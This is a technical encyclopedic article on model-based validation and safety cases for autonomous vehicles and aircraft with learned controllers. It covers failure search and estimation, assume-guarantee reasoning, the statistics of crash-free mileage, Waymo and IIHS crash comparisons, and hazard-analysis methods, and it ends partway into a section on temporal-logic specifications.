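# Model-based validation of autonomous systems and the safety case for learned controllers

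## What it means to validate a system against a model

Model-based validation is a way of judging whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer, is safe. Engineers write an explicit model of the system's surroundings, its sensors and what can go wrong, then test the system against that model or prove that it behaves safely within it. The more familiar method is to run the system many times and count the failures. The two methods support different kinds of claim, and the difference matters most when a system's behaviour is learned from data, because nobody can find out what such a system will do by reading its rules.

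### The parts of the problem

A *controller* is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next, such as how hard to brake or when to climb. Everything outside the controller is the *environment*, including the vehicle's physics, the road, the weather and other traffic. The controller and environment form a *closed loop*. Each action changes the environment, which changes the sensor readings the controller uses to choose its next action. An error in one camera frame can therefore move the car slightly and change what the camera records in the next frame.

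*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) describes this loop as four functions that run in turn at every time step. The true state $s$, such as position and speed, and a random draw $e$ from the environment, such as the lighting, produce an observation $o = g(s, e)$, such as a camera image. A perception component turns the observation into an estimate of the state, $\hat{s} = h(o)$. The control policy picks an action from that estimate, $u = \pi(\hat{s})$, and the next state, $f(s, u)$, follows from the system's physics. Because the policy acts on $\hat{s}$ rather than $s$, a car with a sensible braking rule can still hit a wall if the estimate is wrong.

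A *learned controller* is one whose behaviour comes, wholly or in part, from training on data rather than from written rules. Often the trained part is perception, where a neural network finds objects in images, while the braking rule is a few lines of ordinary code. The controller still counts as learned because its action depends on the network's output. The trained part is growing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe cars and drones that use large language and vision models for reasoning and planning as well as perception. They warn that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the complete system behaves correctly, because information about uncertainty can be lost at each boundary between components.

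A *disturbance* is an uncertain input that the model can vary. In its introduction to the field, the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other drivers and the weather as examples. A single disturbance may do no harm, so validation is usually concerned with whole sequences of them, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

The last part is the *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the aviation example that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. One recorded flight can refute a statement of that kind, but no finite recording can refute "the aircraft eventually reaches its destination", since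 the aircraft might still arrive later.

The aviation rule concerns both aircraft, so nobody can check it by examining one controller alone. This is an advantage for learned controllers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) points out that it is hard to write a formal specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. A requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving is easy to specify without referring to any network. The paper recommends specifying the behaviour of the complete system and judging the trained component by its effect on that behaviour.

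### Two words that authors use differently

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as proof that the product accomplishes its purpose in its intended environment. A car can pass verification and still fail validation. If it is required to detect pedestrians only in daylight, and does, it passes verification, but it may still be dangerous when its owners drive at night.

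Research papers do not keep to this distinction, and use "validation" and "verification" for much the same activity. Corso and colleagues roughly follow NASA's definitions and use "validation" because they study the testing of complete prototypes in simulated operating conditions, but they note that many of the same algorithms can be used for verification. Seshia and colleagues apply "formal verification" to any technique that uses some formal method, including simulation guided by a heuristic to find violations of a formal specification.

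"Validation" can also mean testing the model rather than the vehicle. Peper and colleagues use "verification" for computing how safe a system is within a model, and "validation" for measuring whether the model fits a new environment. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "validation" for checking by experiment whether the conditions under which a property was proved still hold. Separate terms help distinguish the two tasks. Validating the system means judging whether the machine is safe in its real use, while checking the model means judging whether the description of the world is good enough to support that judgment. An engineer can do the second task very well and learn from it that the machine is unsafe.

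### A system, a specification and an algorithm

Corso and colleagues give validation a common formulation in which the system and its environment are fixed and only the disturbances vary. A function $f$, usually a simulator in practice, maps each sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ to a history of states $f(\mathbf{x})$, which either satisfies the specification $\psi$ or violates it. (This $f$ covers a full run of the loop, whereas Peper and colleagues' $f$ covers a single step of the physics.) A probability density $p(\mathbf{x})$, based on expert knowledge or data, describes how likely each sequence is in the real environment.

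Three tasks follow. *Falsification* is the search for any $\mathbf{x}$ whose history violates $\psi$. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the violating sequence with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$, on the reasoning that engineers should repair probable failures before freakish ones. Failure probability estimation computes the chance that a sequence drawn from $p$ violates $\psi$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

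The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the run fails and zero otherwise, so the formula gives the average failure rate, with each situation weighted by its probability under the model.

The survey does not cover proof, but *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) does. This textbook, which shares three of its four authors with the survey, puts search and estimation in one framework with formal methods such as reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can reach. In this framework, an engineer supplies a system and a specification, and an algorithm returns a failure, a failure rate or a guarantee that no permitted disturbance leads to a failure.

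A search for failures doesn't need probabilities, but an estimated failure rate is only as accurate as $p$. A guarantee requires limits on the possible disturbances, and usually a system simple enough, or open enough to inspection, for exhaustive reasoning. Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this. A search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist, and the Stanford AI Lab considered it an open question how confident one can be after such a search.

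JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a conference talk based on the textbook, applies the whole scheme to one small case. Two aircraft are on a collision course, and the controller that has to keep them apart may receive inaccurate observations. The demonstration specifies the safety property, searches for the rare runs that end in a collision, estimates their probability, and computes the set of states the aircraft can reach if the observation errors stay within fixed bounds. The controller may be a neural network that the software treats as a black box.

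An even smaller example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at a steady speed and has to brake. The distance at which its learned detector first picks out the obstacle varies between approaches with the light, the background and the quirks of the trained network. After a short delay, the car brakes at a constant rate. If the detector picks out the obstacle too late for the car to stop, the car hits it. The example is invented and has a single disturbance, whereas a real journey has thousands.

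The sighting distance is that disturbance. The environment model combines the physics of braking with a probability distribution for the sighting distance, and the specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. A falsification algorithm would return one sighting distance short enough to cause a crash. An estimation algorithm would return the share of approaches that end in a crash. A proof would show that the car cannot crash if the detector always reports the obstacle before the car is within a stated distance of it, but whether the detector does so would have to be checked separately.

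### Counting outcomes and reasoning from causes

Statistical testing is a simpler method, in which a test team drives the same car at the obstacle repeatedly, counts the crashes and infers a crash rate. Each run is only a pass or a fail, so a car that stops a few centimetres from the obstacle gets the same result as one that stops well short of it.

A team that works from a model can use the same approaches. It records the sighting distance each time, fits a distribution to the records, checks the fit, and combines the distribution with the physics of braking to work out how often a sighting will come too late. Both teams rely on data, but only the second uses it to describe the cause and reason from that description. It learns more from each trial, because even a late sighting that ended safely is evidence of how late sightings can be. Its data also remain useful after some changes to the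 car. If the manufacturer fits stronger brakes, the crash count no longer applies, but the sighting records stay valid as long as the detector and the conditions are the same.

Computing the crash rate from a fitted curve introduces a new source of error. The rate depends on the shape of the distribution at very short distances, where the team may have few records or none. If the chosen curve falls too fast there, the computed rate will be too low, and a test record without crashes will not reveal the error. Counting crashes requires no such curve, but it depends on future journeys resembling the trial ones and needs an enormous number of trials when failures are rare.

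Simulation can serve as either statistical testing or model-based validation. A developer who runs a simulator for millions of kilometres and reports the number of collisions has done statistical testing in simulation. The result applies to real roads only to the extent that the simulated pedestrians, sensors and tyres behave like real ones in the ways that affect collisions. It becomes model-based evidence once someone has written down which behaviours must match and tested whether they do. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a software toolkit that serves this purpose, among others. Designers use a probabilistic programming language to state their assumptions about the environment, including the assumptions about data distribution on which the trained components depend.

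Assumptions can be wrong even when they are written down. *Sciduction* (2012), on verification in general, observes that the environment model is usually built by hand and that engineers can miss bugs because they have modelled the environment incorrectly. City traffic is even harder to model, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that a model of rush hour would need. Engineers using formal methods usually let the model include more behaviour than is possible, so that it leaves out nothing real. Seshia and colleagues expect that in traffic this would overwhelm engineers with failures that could never happen. This is a serious objection to any claim that a model is complete, but an incomplete model can still expose a real fault.

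### "Safe, if the model holds"

The result of validating a system against a model is conditional on that model. Logicians once described verification as showing that a system $M$ has a property $P$. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that researchers who study reactive systems often add a description of the environment, $E$, to make their assumptions explicit. For a control system, $E$ describes the part that closes the feedback loop.

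Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the condition a formal shape. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of the model and of the material that went into it, such as training data and calibration logs. An operational guarantee $G$ is a property of the real machine in its real surroundings. An assumption $A$ links the two, and it has to be a statement that could turn out false:

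$$\hat{G} \wedge A \Rightarrow G$$

In other words, the system is safe if the model holds. For the braking car, $A$ includes the claims that the tyres grip as modelled and that sightings on the road follow the distribution the team fitted on the test track. If it rains, $A$ may be false. The car might still stop in time, but the calculation would no longer give any reason to expect it.

To see how carefully researchers state these conditions, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and the monitoring of systems in operation, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more labels. Of all the labels, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling, chiefly how the system had been simplified and whether the simplification was valid. Only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception, and explicit assumptions about neural networks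 were rare even where the system contained one. Li and colleagues selected the papers for variety and included only those with clear guarantees, so these shares describe academic work and may not apply to industry. The gap still matters for the braking example, which depends almost entirely on the detector, the part this literature most often leaves undescribed.

Peper and colleagues try to quantify how likely it is that a model still holds in a new environment. From data gathered in one environment, they build a model that gives a range for each probability of a perception error. A program then computes the worst case within those ranges to show that the system is safe with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Next they use fresh data from a new environment to calculate the probability, at least $1 - \gamma$, that its error probabilities lie within the ranges. They can then say, with confidence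 $1 - \gamma$, that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least $1 - \beta$. When the surroundings change, the confidence drops, and the user can see the drop. The demonstrations were small, an artificial waypoint-following task and a standard toy problem in which a car rocks its way up a hill. The method also assumes that the control policy and the physics are known, so the confidence does not account for errors in either.

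Some of a model's assumptions can be tested only while the system is operating. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that even when software has been proved correct, measurements during operation are needed to check whether the model faithfully represents the surroundings and the effects of the actuators. Seshia and colleagues therefore want designers to prefer assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. For example, "the road is dry" is easier to monitor than "the road resembles the training data", because a car can carry a sensor for water.

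The work has a natural order, close to that of Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*. Engineers first decide what counts as a failure and write it into a specification. They build a model of the environment, the sensors and their faults, fit it to data and check it against the real world. They use the model to search for failures, estimate how often failures occur and, where the system permits, prove that some class of them cannot occur. They then limit what the controller may do in operation and monitor the assumptions on which the results depend. Finally, they assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In practice, engineers return to earlier steps, because a failure may reveal a fault in the system, a gap in the specification or a mistake in the model, and they have to work out which.

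## How far test results alone support a safety claim for a learned controller

Serious crashes are so rare that a self-driving car can go for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. A short calculation gives the distance a fleet must drive without a serious crash before its record is meaningful evidence of safety, and that distance determines which safety claims testing can support.

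### The failure-free distance

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile and its failures are independent of one another. The number of failures in $n$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, unconnected events. The probability of covering all $n$ miles without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester who wants to show that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ accepts some small probability $\alpha$ that luck alone produced the clean record. The run must be long enough that a car failing at rate $\lambda$ would complete it with probability $\alpha$ at most. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = \alpha$ gives the shortest such distance:

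$$n = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln \alpha$ is about 3. A car at the limit would therefore fail about three times, on average, over the required distance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied an equivalent formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Accepting 50 per cent confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for vehicle components, would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but a car whose true death rate equalled the 2013 rate would then pass half the time.

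A single death during the run raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer car would need even more miles, because deaths would accumulate more slowly. More common outcomes take far fewer miles to test. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate.

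The braking example shows the same problem in a case where the true crash rate is known. The car travels at 20 m/s, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 35 metres to stop. Its sighting distance follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The car crashes only when the sighting distance is at least five standard deviations below the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million approaches. A team that only counted crashes would need about 10 million crash-free approaches to show that the crash rate was no higher than this. After a thousand crash-free approaches, it could claim only that the car crashes less than about once in 330 approaches.

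The formula also depends on Poisson assumptions, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) list in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*: two failures never happen at the same moment, the expected number of failures grows in proportion to distance, and one failure does not alter the chance of another. The last assumption is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same controller, because a new style of roadworks could cause dozens of cars to fail in the same week.

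### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. By the formula, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Even a target this strict leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement left out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

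*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units running together would take 114 years to produce one. Faster testing shortens the wait only for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a single unit would take 1.32 years. Tests of that length would save no time for a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs every second.

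Testers also repair the faults they find, but each further gain in reliability takes more testing. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the faults that remain are the ones it seldom triggers. Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth, but their fitted curve reached the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

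Both papers concern handwritten software, so the shortage of test time predates learned controllers, and replacing a network with ordinary code would not remove it.

### What Waymo's record establishes

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, now publishes a regularly updated comparison with human drivers and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure was for miles without a death, measured against a national average for all roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately in its comparison.

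The result for serious injuries is much clearer. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in 0.21 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 58 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had about 3, a reduction of 95 per cent. Three is a small count, but chance cannot explain so large a gap. The exact 95 per cent Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent if the human figure is correct.

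The human figure is harder to get right. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, because the mileage data do not allow it. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. To match police records, Waymo also omits crashes in which nothing touched its own car, so a crash that a robotaxi caused between two other vehicles would not count. Some choices work against the company. For example, Waymo does not correct for serious human crashes missing from police records, although it thinks people probably under-report crashes more than it does.

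An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 977 incidents that operators of driverless cars had reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and excludes those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation. The researchers read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40) for all these crashes and 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) for those with injuries.

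Neither source establishes whether driverless cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars, while human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At the human rate, a fleet would average 1.1 involvements over 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none. The expected number over Waymo's full 271.3 million miles would be about six, so few that one more fatal crash could determine whether the difference was statistically significant. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths.

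Teoh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is a matter of judgment. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the counted crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

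The narrow intervals understate how much the result depends on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, whereas the IIHS researchers average over a wider urban area that includes Oakland. The robotaxis' crash rate is much lower than either benchmark, by 90 per cent in one comparison and 76 per cent in the other. If the true advantage had been small, the choice of benchmark could have determined whether the robotaxis appeared safer than human drivers.

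Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because none of them publishes enough mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Starting the count again after an update

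Waymo's mileage total combines many versions of its software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research and notes that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics. The combined total can be used to assess whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes. Someone deciding whether to release the next version needs to know whether that version is safe, but earlier versions drove most of the miles.

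Insurers face this problem when they set a price. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as an abrupt change in the insured risk. It matches 648 Waymo crashes to 116 million miles in four cities and calculates how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own record, with the rest going to the wider average. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 would mean relying on the city's record alone. Dividing the data further by software version and period leaves little in each group.

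A large fleet can rebuild some of the evidence quickly. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The table applies the failure-free formula at 95 per cent confidence, using Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries and Kalra and Paddock's national rates for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free distance | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph | Time at 4 million miles a week |
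|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million miles | 26 days | 3 days |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million miles | 65 days | 7 days |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 21 | 14.3 million miles | 8 months | 25 days |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years | 69 weeks |

A new version could therefore pass the serious-injury test in under four weeks, which the test fleets of 2016 could not have done. But passing would show only that the new version is no worse than human drivers, and its predecessor was far safer than they are. A version that had serious crashes at ten times Waymo's rate to date would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing the test by driving 14.3 million miles without one. To show that an update is no worse than Waymo's record, the fleet would have to drive about 271 million miles without a serious crash. That would take 68 weeks,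 and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

Most of these miles also have to be driven after release, because test drives with a trained person at the wheel can't reach the scale of a commercial service. Passengers and pedestrians are therefore exposed to the new version while the evidence builds up. If it is exactly as deadly as the average human driver, about three people will die over the 275 million miles. Waymo therefore describes its crash comparison as validation after deployment and relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

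Miles driven with an old version could count as evidence for a new one if there were good reason to expect the two to behave alike. That reason cannot come from the crash count. It has to come from knowing what changed and how the change affects the car's behaviour, which is particularly difficult with learned controllers.

### Why each test tells less about a learned controller

A test shows what a controller did in one situation. Any conclusion about untested situations needs a reason to expect similar behaviour there. Conventional software engineering supplies several such reasons, but most of them are weaker or absent when the controller is learned.

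In a hand-written braking program, an engineer can trace a function to a stated purpose, such as "calculate the stopping distance from the current speed", and test the function against it. Nobody writes a requirement for an individual weight in a neural network, so testers can judge what the whole network does but can't build confidence in it by checking each part. Badly documented ordinary software also lacks such requirements, but its owners can write them.

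Code coverage is also much less meaningful for a neural network. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the program's lines or branches their tests have run, so they can see which branches remain untested. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so one photograph of an empty road runs almost all of its code. Full coverage therefore doesn't show whether the network can recognise a pedestrian in fog. Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that existing testing theory bases its coverage criteria on a model of the system, and that autonomous systems would need far more powerful models, along with a formal definition of success.

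Even in ordinary software, passing tests on two inputs does not guarantee correct behaviour on the inputs between them. If a beam holds one tonne and three tonnes, an engineer can safely assume that it holds two. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of an identifiable stress. In written code, however, a reviewer can find many of the places where behaviour changes, such as a rule that applies above 30 miles per hour, and test on both sides. A neural network's behaviour can also change sharply, but the boundaries are set by training and lie among millions of possible combinations of pixel values, which makes them harder to find. If the braking car's detector picks out an obstacle in good time under a grey sky and at dusk, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will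 do so when the sun is low.

More tests do little to fill these gaps. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles that compound each other. The number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the surroundings, and dangerous events are so rare that most of the collected data carries little information about them. Engineers testing a hand-written controller in the same traffic would face both obstacles, but they could at least use the structure of its code to decide which situations to treat as equivalent.

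Updates are risky for both hand-written and learned software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. Strictly, then, test results from before even a small patch no longer count as evidence for the patched program. A programmer who changes one function can still show that the rest of the code is the same, and argue that much of the earlier evidence applies. Retraining a network can change every weight, which leaves no unchanged part to support that argument. Sifakis and Harel add that makers of autonomous vehicles can modify critical software by over-the-air updates, contrary to standard engineering practice.

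A change in conditions can also undermine the record of any program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. The same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A learned controller is further weakened because its behaviour depends on which conditions appeared in its training data. A move to new roads can expose faults that did not show up on the old ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to the site's report that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its good results gave no evidence about that danger.

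### How much weight to give the miles

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, argued that statistical validation of driverless cars was infeasible, and proposed an alternative that included explicit rules for keeping a safe distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives Mobileye's estimate that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to validate a fatality rate 99.9 per cent below that of human-driven cars. Even at Waymo's 4 million miles a week, that would take 144 years. The conclusion holds for so strict a target, and for any attempt to prove a low death rate before release. But Waymo's fleet has now supported the more modest claim that a service causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, with less than a hundredth of the 30 billion miles.

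Others regard the fleet data as close to decisive. Waymo cites medical professionals who call a record of this kind a public health breakthrough, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes the IIHS study as some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform human drivers. Road data have an advantage over any model because they include crashes with causes that no engineer thought to include in a model. They leave little doubt that Waymo's service has so far injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but they cannot show whether next month's software is as good or whether a competitor's cars are safe. Waymo does not treat the comparison with human drivers as proof that its cars are safe enough.

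Sifakis and Harel argue that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based engineering, and that systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving commands, are too hard to explain to be trusted in critical uses. They favour hybrid designs that combine learned and model-based parts, and they see simulation and testing as the only realistic way to validate a complete system. Their criticism applies to model-based validation as much as to counting miles, and it is strongest against attempts to prove a whole car safe at the design stage. A narrower model, such as one of how late a detector may report an obstacle, is much easier to check.

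If models could replace road testing, the mileage problem would matter less. In work funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues examined proposed methods for reducing the problem. They asked whether the saving can be quantified, what could invalidate the result, which steps of the argument are missing, and whether the method works on a system whose insides are hidden. Several methods looked promising, but all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

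A Level 3 car drives itself under some conditions but can ask a person to take over, while a Level 2 system needs a driver to supervise it constantly. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft international standard under which it is appropriate to test Level 3 cars for about as many miles as today's Level 2 systems. If developers calculated the distance for Level 3 the way they do for Level 2, it would be too long to drive. A developer who follows the draft therefore needs other evidence as well, and has to show why that evidence can substitute for the miles not driven.

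## Defining what counts as a failure

Engineers must define what counts as unsafe before they can test whether an autonomous system is safe. They state where the system will operate, list the hazards there, trace their causes, write rules that a computer can check, and decide how often the system may break them. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because a controller can pass every test and still have an accident that the definition left out.

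### Operating conditions and hazards

The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions for which engineers design the system. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the development of BMW's first Level 3 car, which drives itself only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This narrow domain removes many hazards, such as junctions. Uber chose a much wider domain for its 2018 tests in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cars drove mapped routes on urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, in any light and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The designers of such a car have to deal with whatever can plausibly happen on those roads, including people crossing where they shouldn't.

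Carmakers can list hazards by following ISO 21448, an international standard on systems that may be dangerous even when nothing is broken. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, engineers list the vehicle's possible hazardous behaviours and drop one only if every hazard it could cause is either generally controllable or harmless. They also look beyond the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system brakes when nothing is in the way. This behaviour stays on the list because the driver behind may be unable to avoid a collision.

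The braking example therefore needs a second hazard, unnecessary braking. A car that stopped for every shadow would satisfy the specification so far, which requires only that the car never touch the obstacle. Making the detector more sensitive reduces late braking but usually causes more false alarms, and engineers who have listed only one of these hazards will not notice that they are making the other worse.

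### Tracing hazards to their causes

To build a *fault tree*, analysts start with the accident and work downwards, asking at each level what could have caused it. The braking car might hit the obstacle because its brakes are weak or because the command to brake came late, and the command might be late because the computer stalled or the detector was slow. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts work upwards, asking how each component could fail and following the effects through to the whole vehicle. They often score each failure mode for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the scores to decide what to deal with first. Both methods are well suited to broken parts, such as a leaking brake line or a dead camera.

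Some accidents happen without any broken parts. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. While operators were warming up a reactor, unexpected reactions produced gas. A protection system closed the route to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The safety devices had worked as designed. Everyone had believed that the catalyst could not react with the warming liquid. Tests had shown this for an earlier version, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

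Leveson's method, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and ask how each command could be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, too early, too late, stopped too soon or applied too long. In the braking car, the controller might release the brakes because the detector loses the obstacle for a few frames. An FMEA that considered only a failed camera and failed brakes would miss this, because both are working.

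The evidence that STPA finds more hazards is mixed. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Of the 30 distinct hazards, 13 appeared on both lists. Only the STPA list included incorrect input from the object detector, and only the FMEA list included an attacker posing as a measuring device. The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results, but with one system and few analysts, the differences may be due as much to the people as to the methods.

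A long list can also be incomplete. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where experts used HAZOP, a method that examines deviations from the intended design. They generated 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Using several methods is a reasonable precaution. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA among the available techniques and describes STPA as important for finding dangerous interactions in complex systems.

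### When the system works as designed

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic and software faults, assumes the intended behaviour is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If nobody has written a requirement to slow down for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the standard's process will not produce a safety measure against it.

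A car with learned perception might be required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. Werling and colleagues say that no current perception system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always find violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible here.

ISO 21448 deals with both problems. It calls a weakness in the specification or the implementation an *insufficiency*, and a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour a *triggering condition*. If the braking car's detector is poor at picking out grey objects against glare, that is an insufficiency. Low sun behind a grey van is a triggering condition. Together they make the car brake late, even though both the sunlight and the detector's performance may be as expected.

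The standard separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones because they need different evidence. Once engineers know about the low sun, they can recreate it, measure the delay, improve the detector or keep the car off the road at that hour. They can't do this for unknown scenarios, so the standard recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests to find them. The developer must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable for both groups, which raises the problem of mileage again for the unknown group. Werling and colleagues also complain that the standard suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle among its components without clearly explaining how.

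### From an English sentence to a formula

A computer cannot check a requirement until someone has removed its ambiguities. Take the sentence "Whenever the detector reports an obstacle, the car must start to brake within half a second and keep braking until it has stopped." *Temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, expresses it as:

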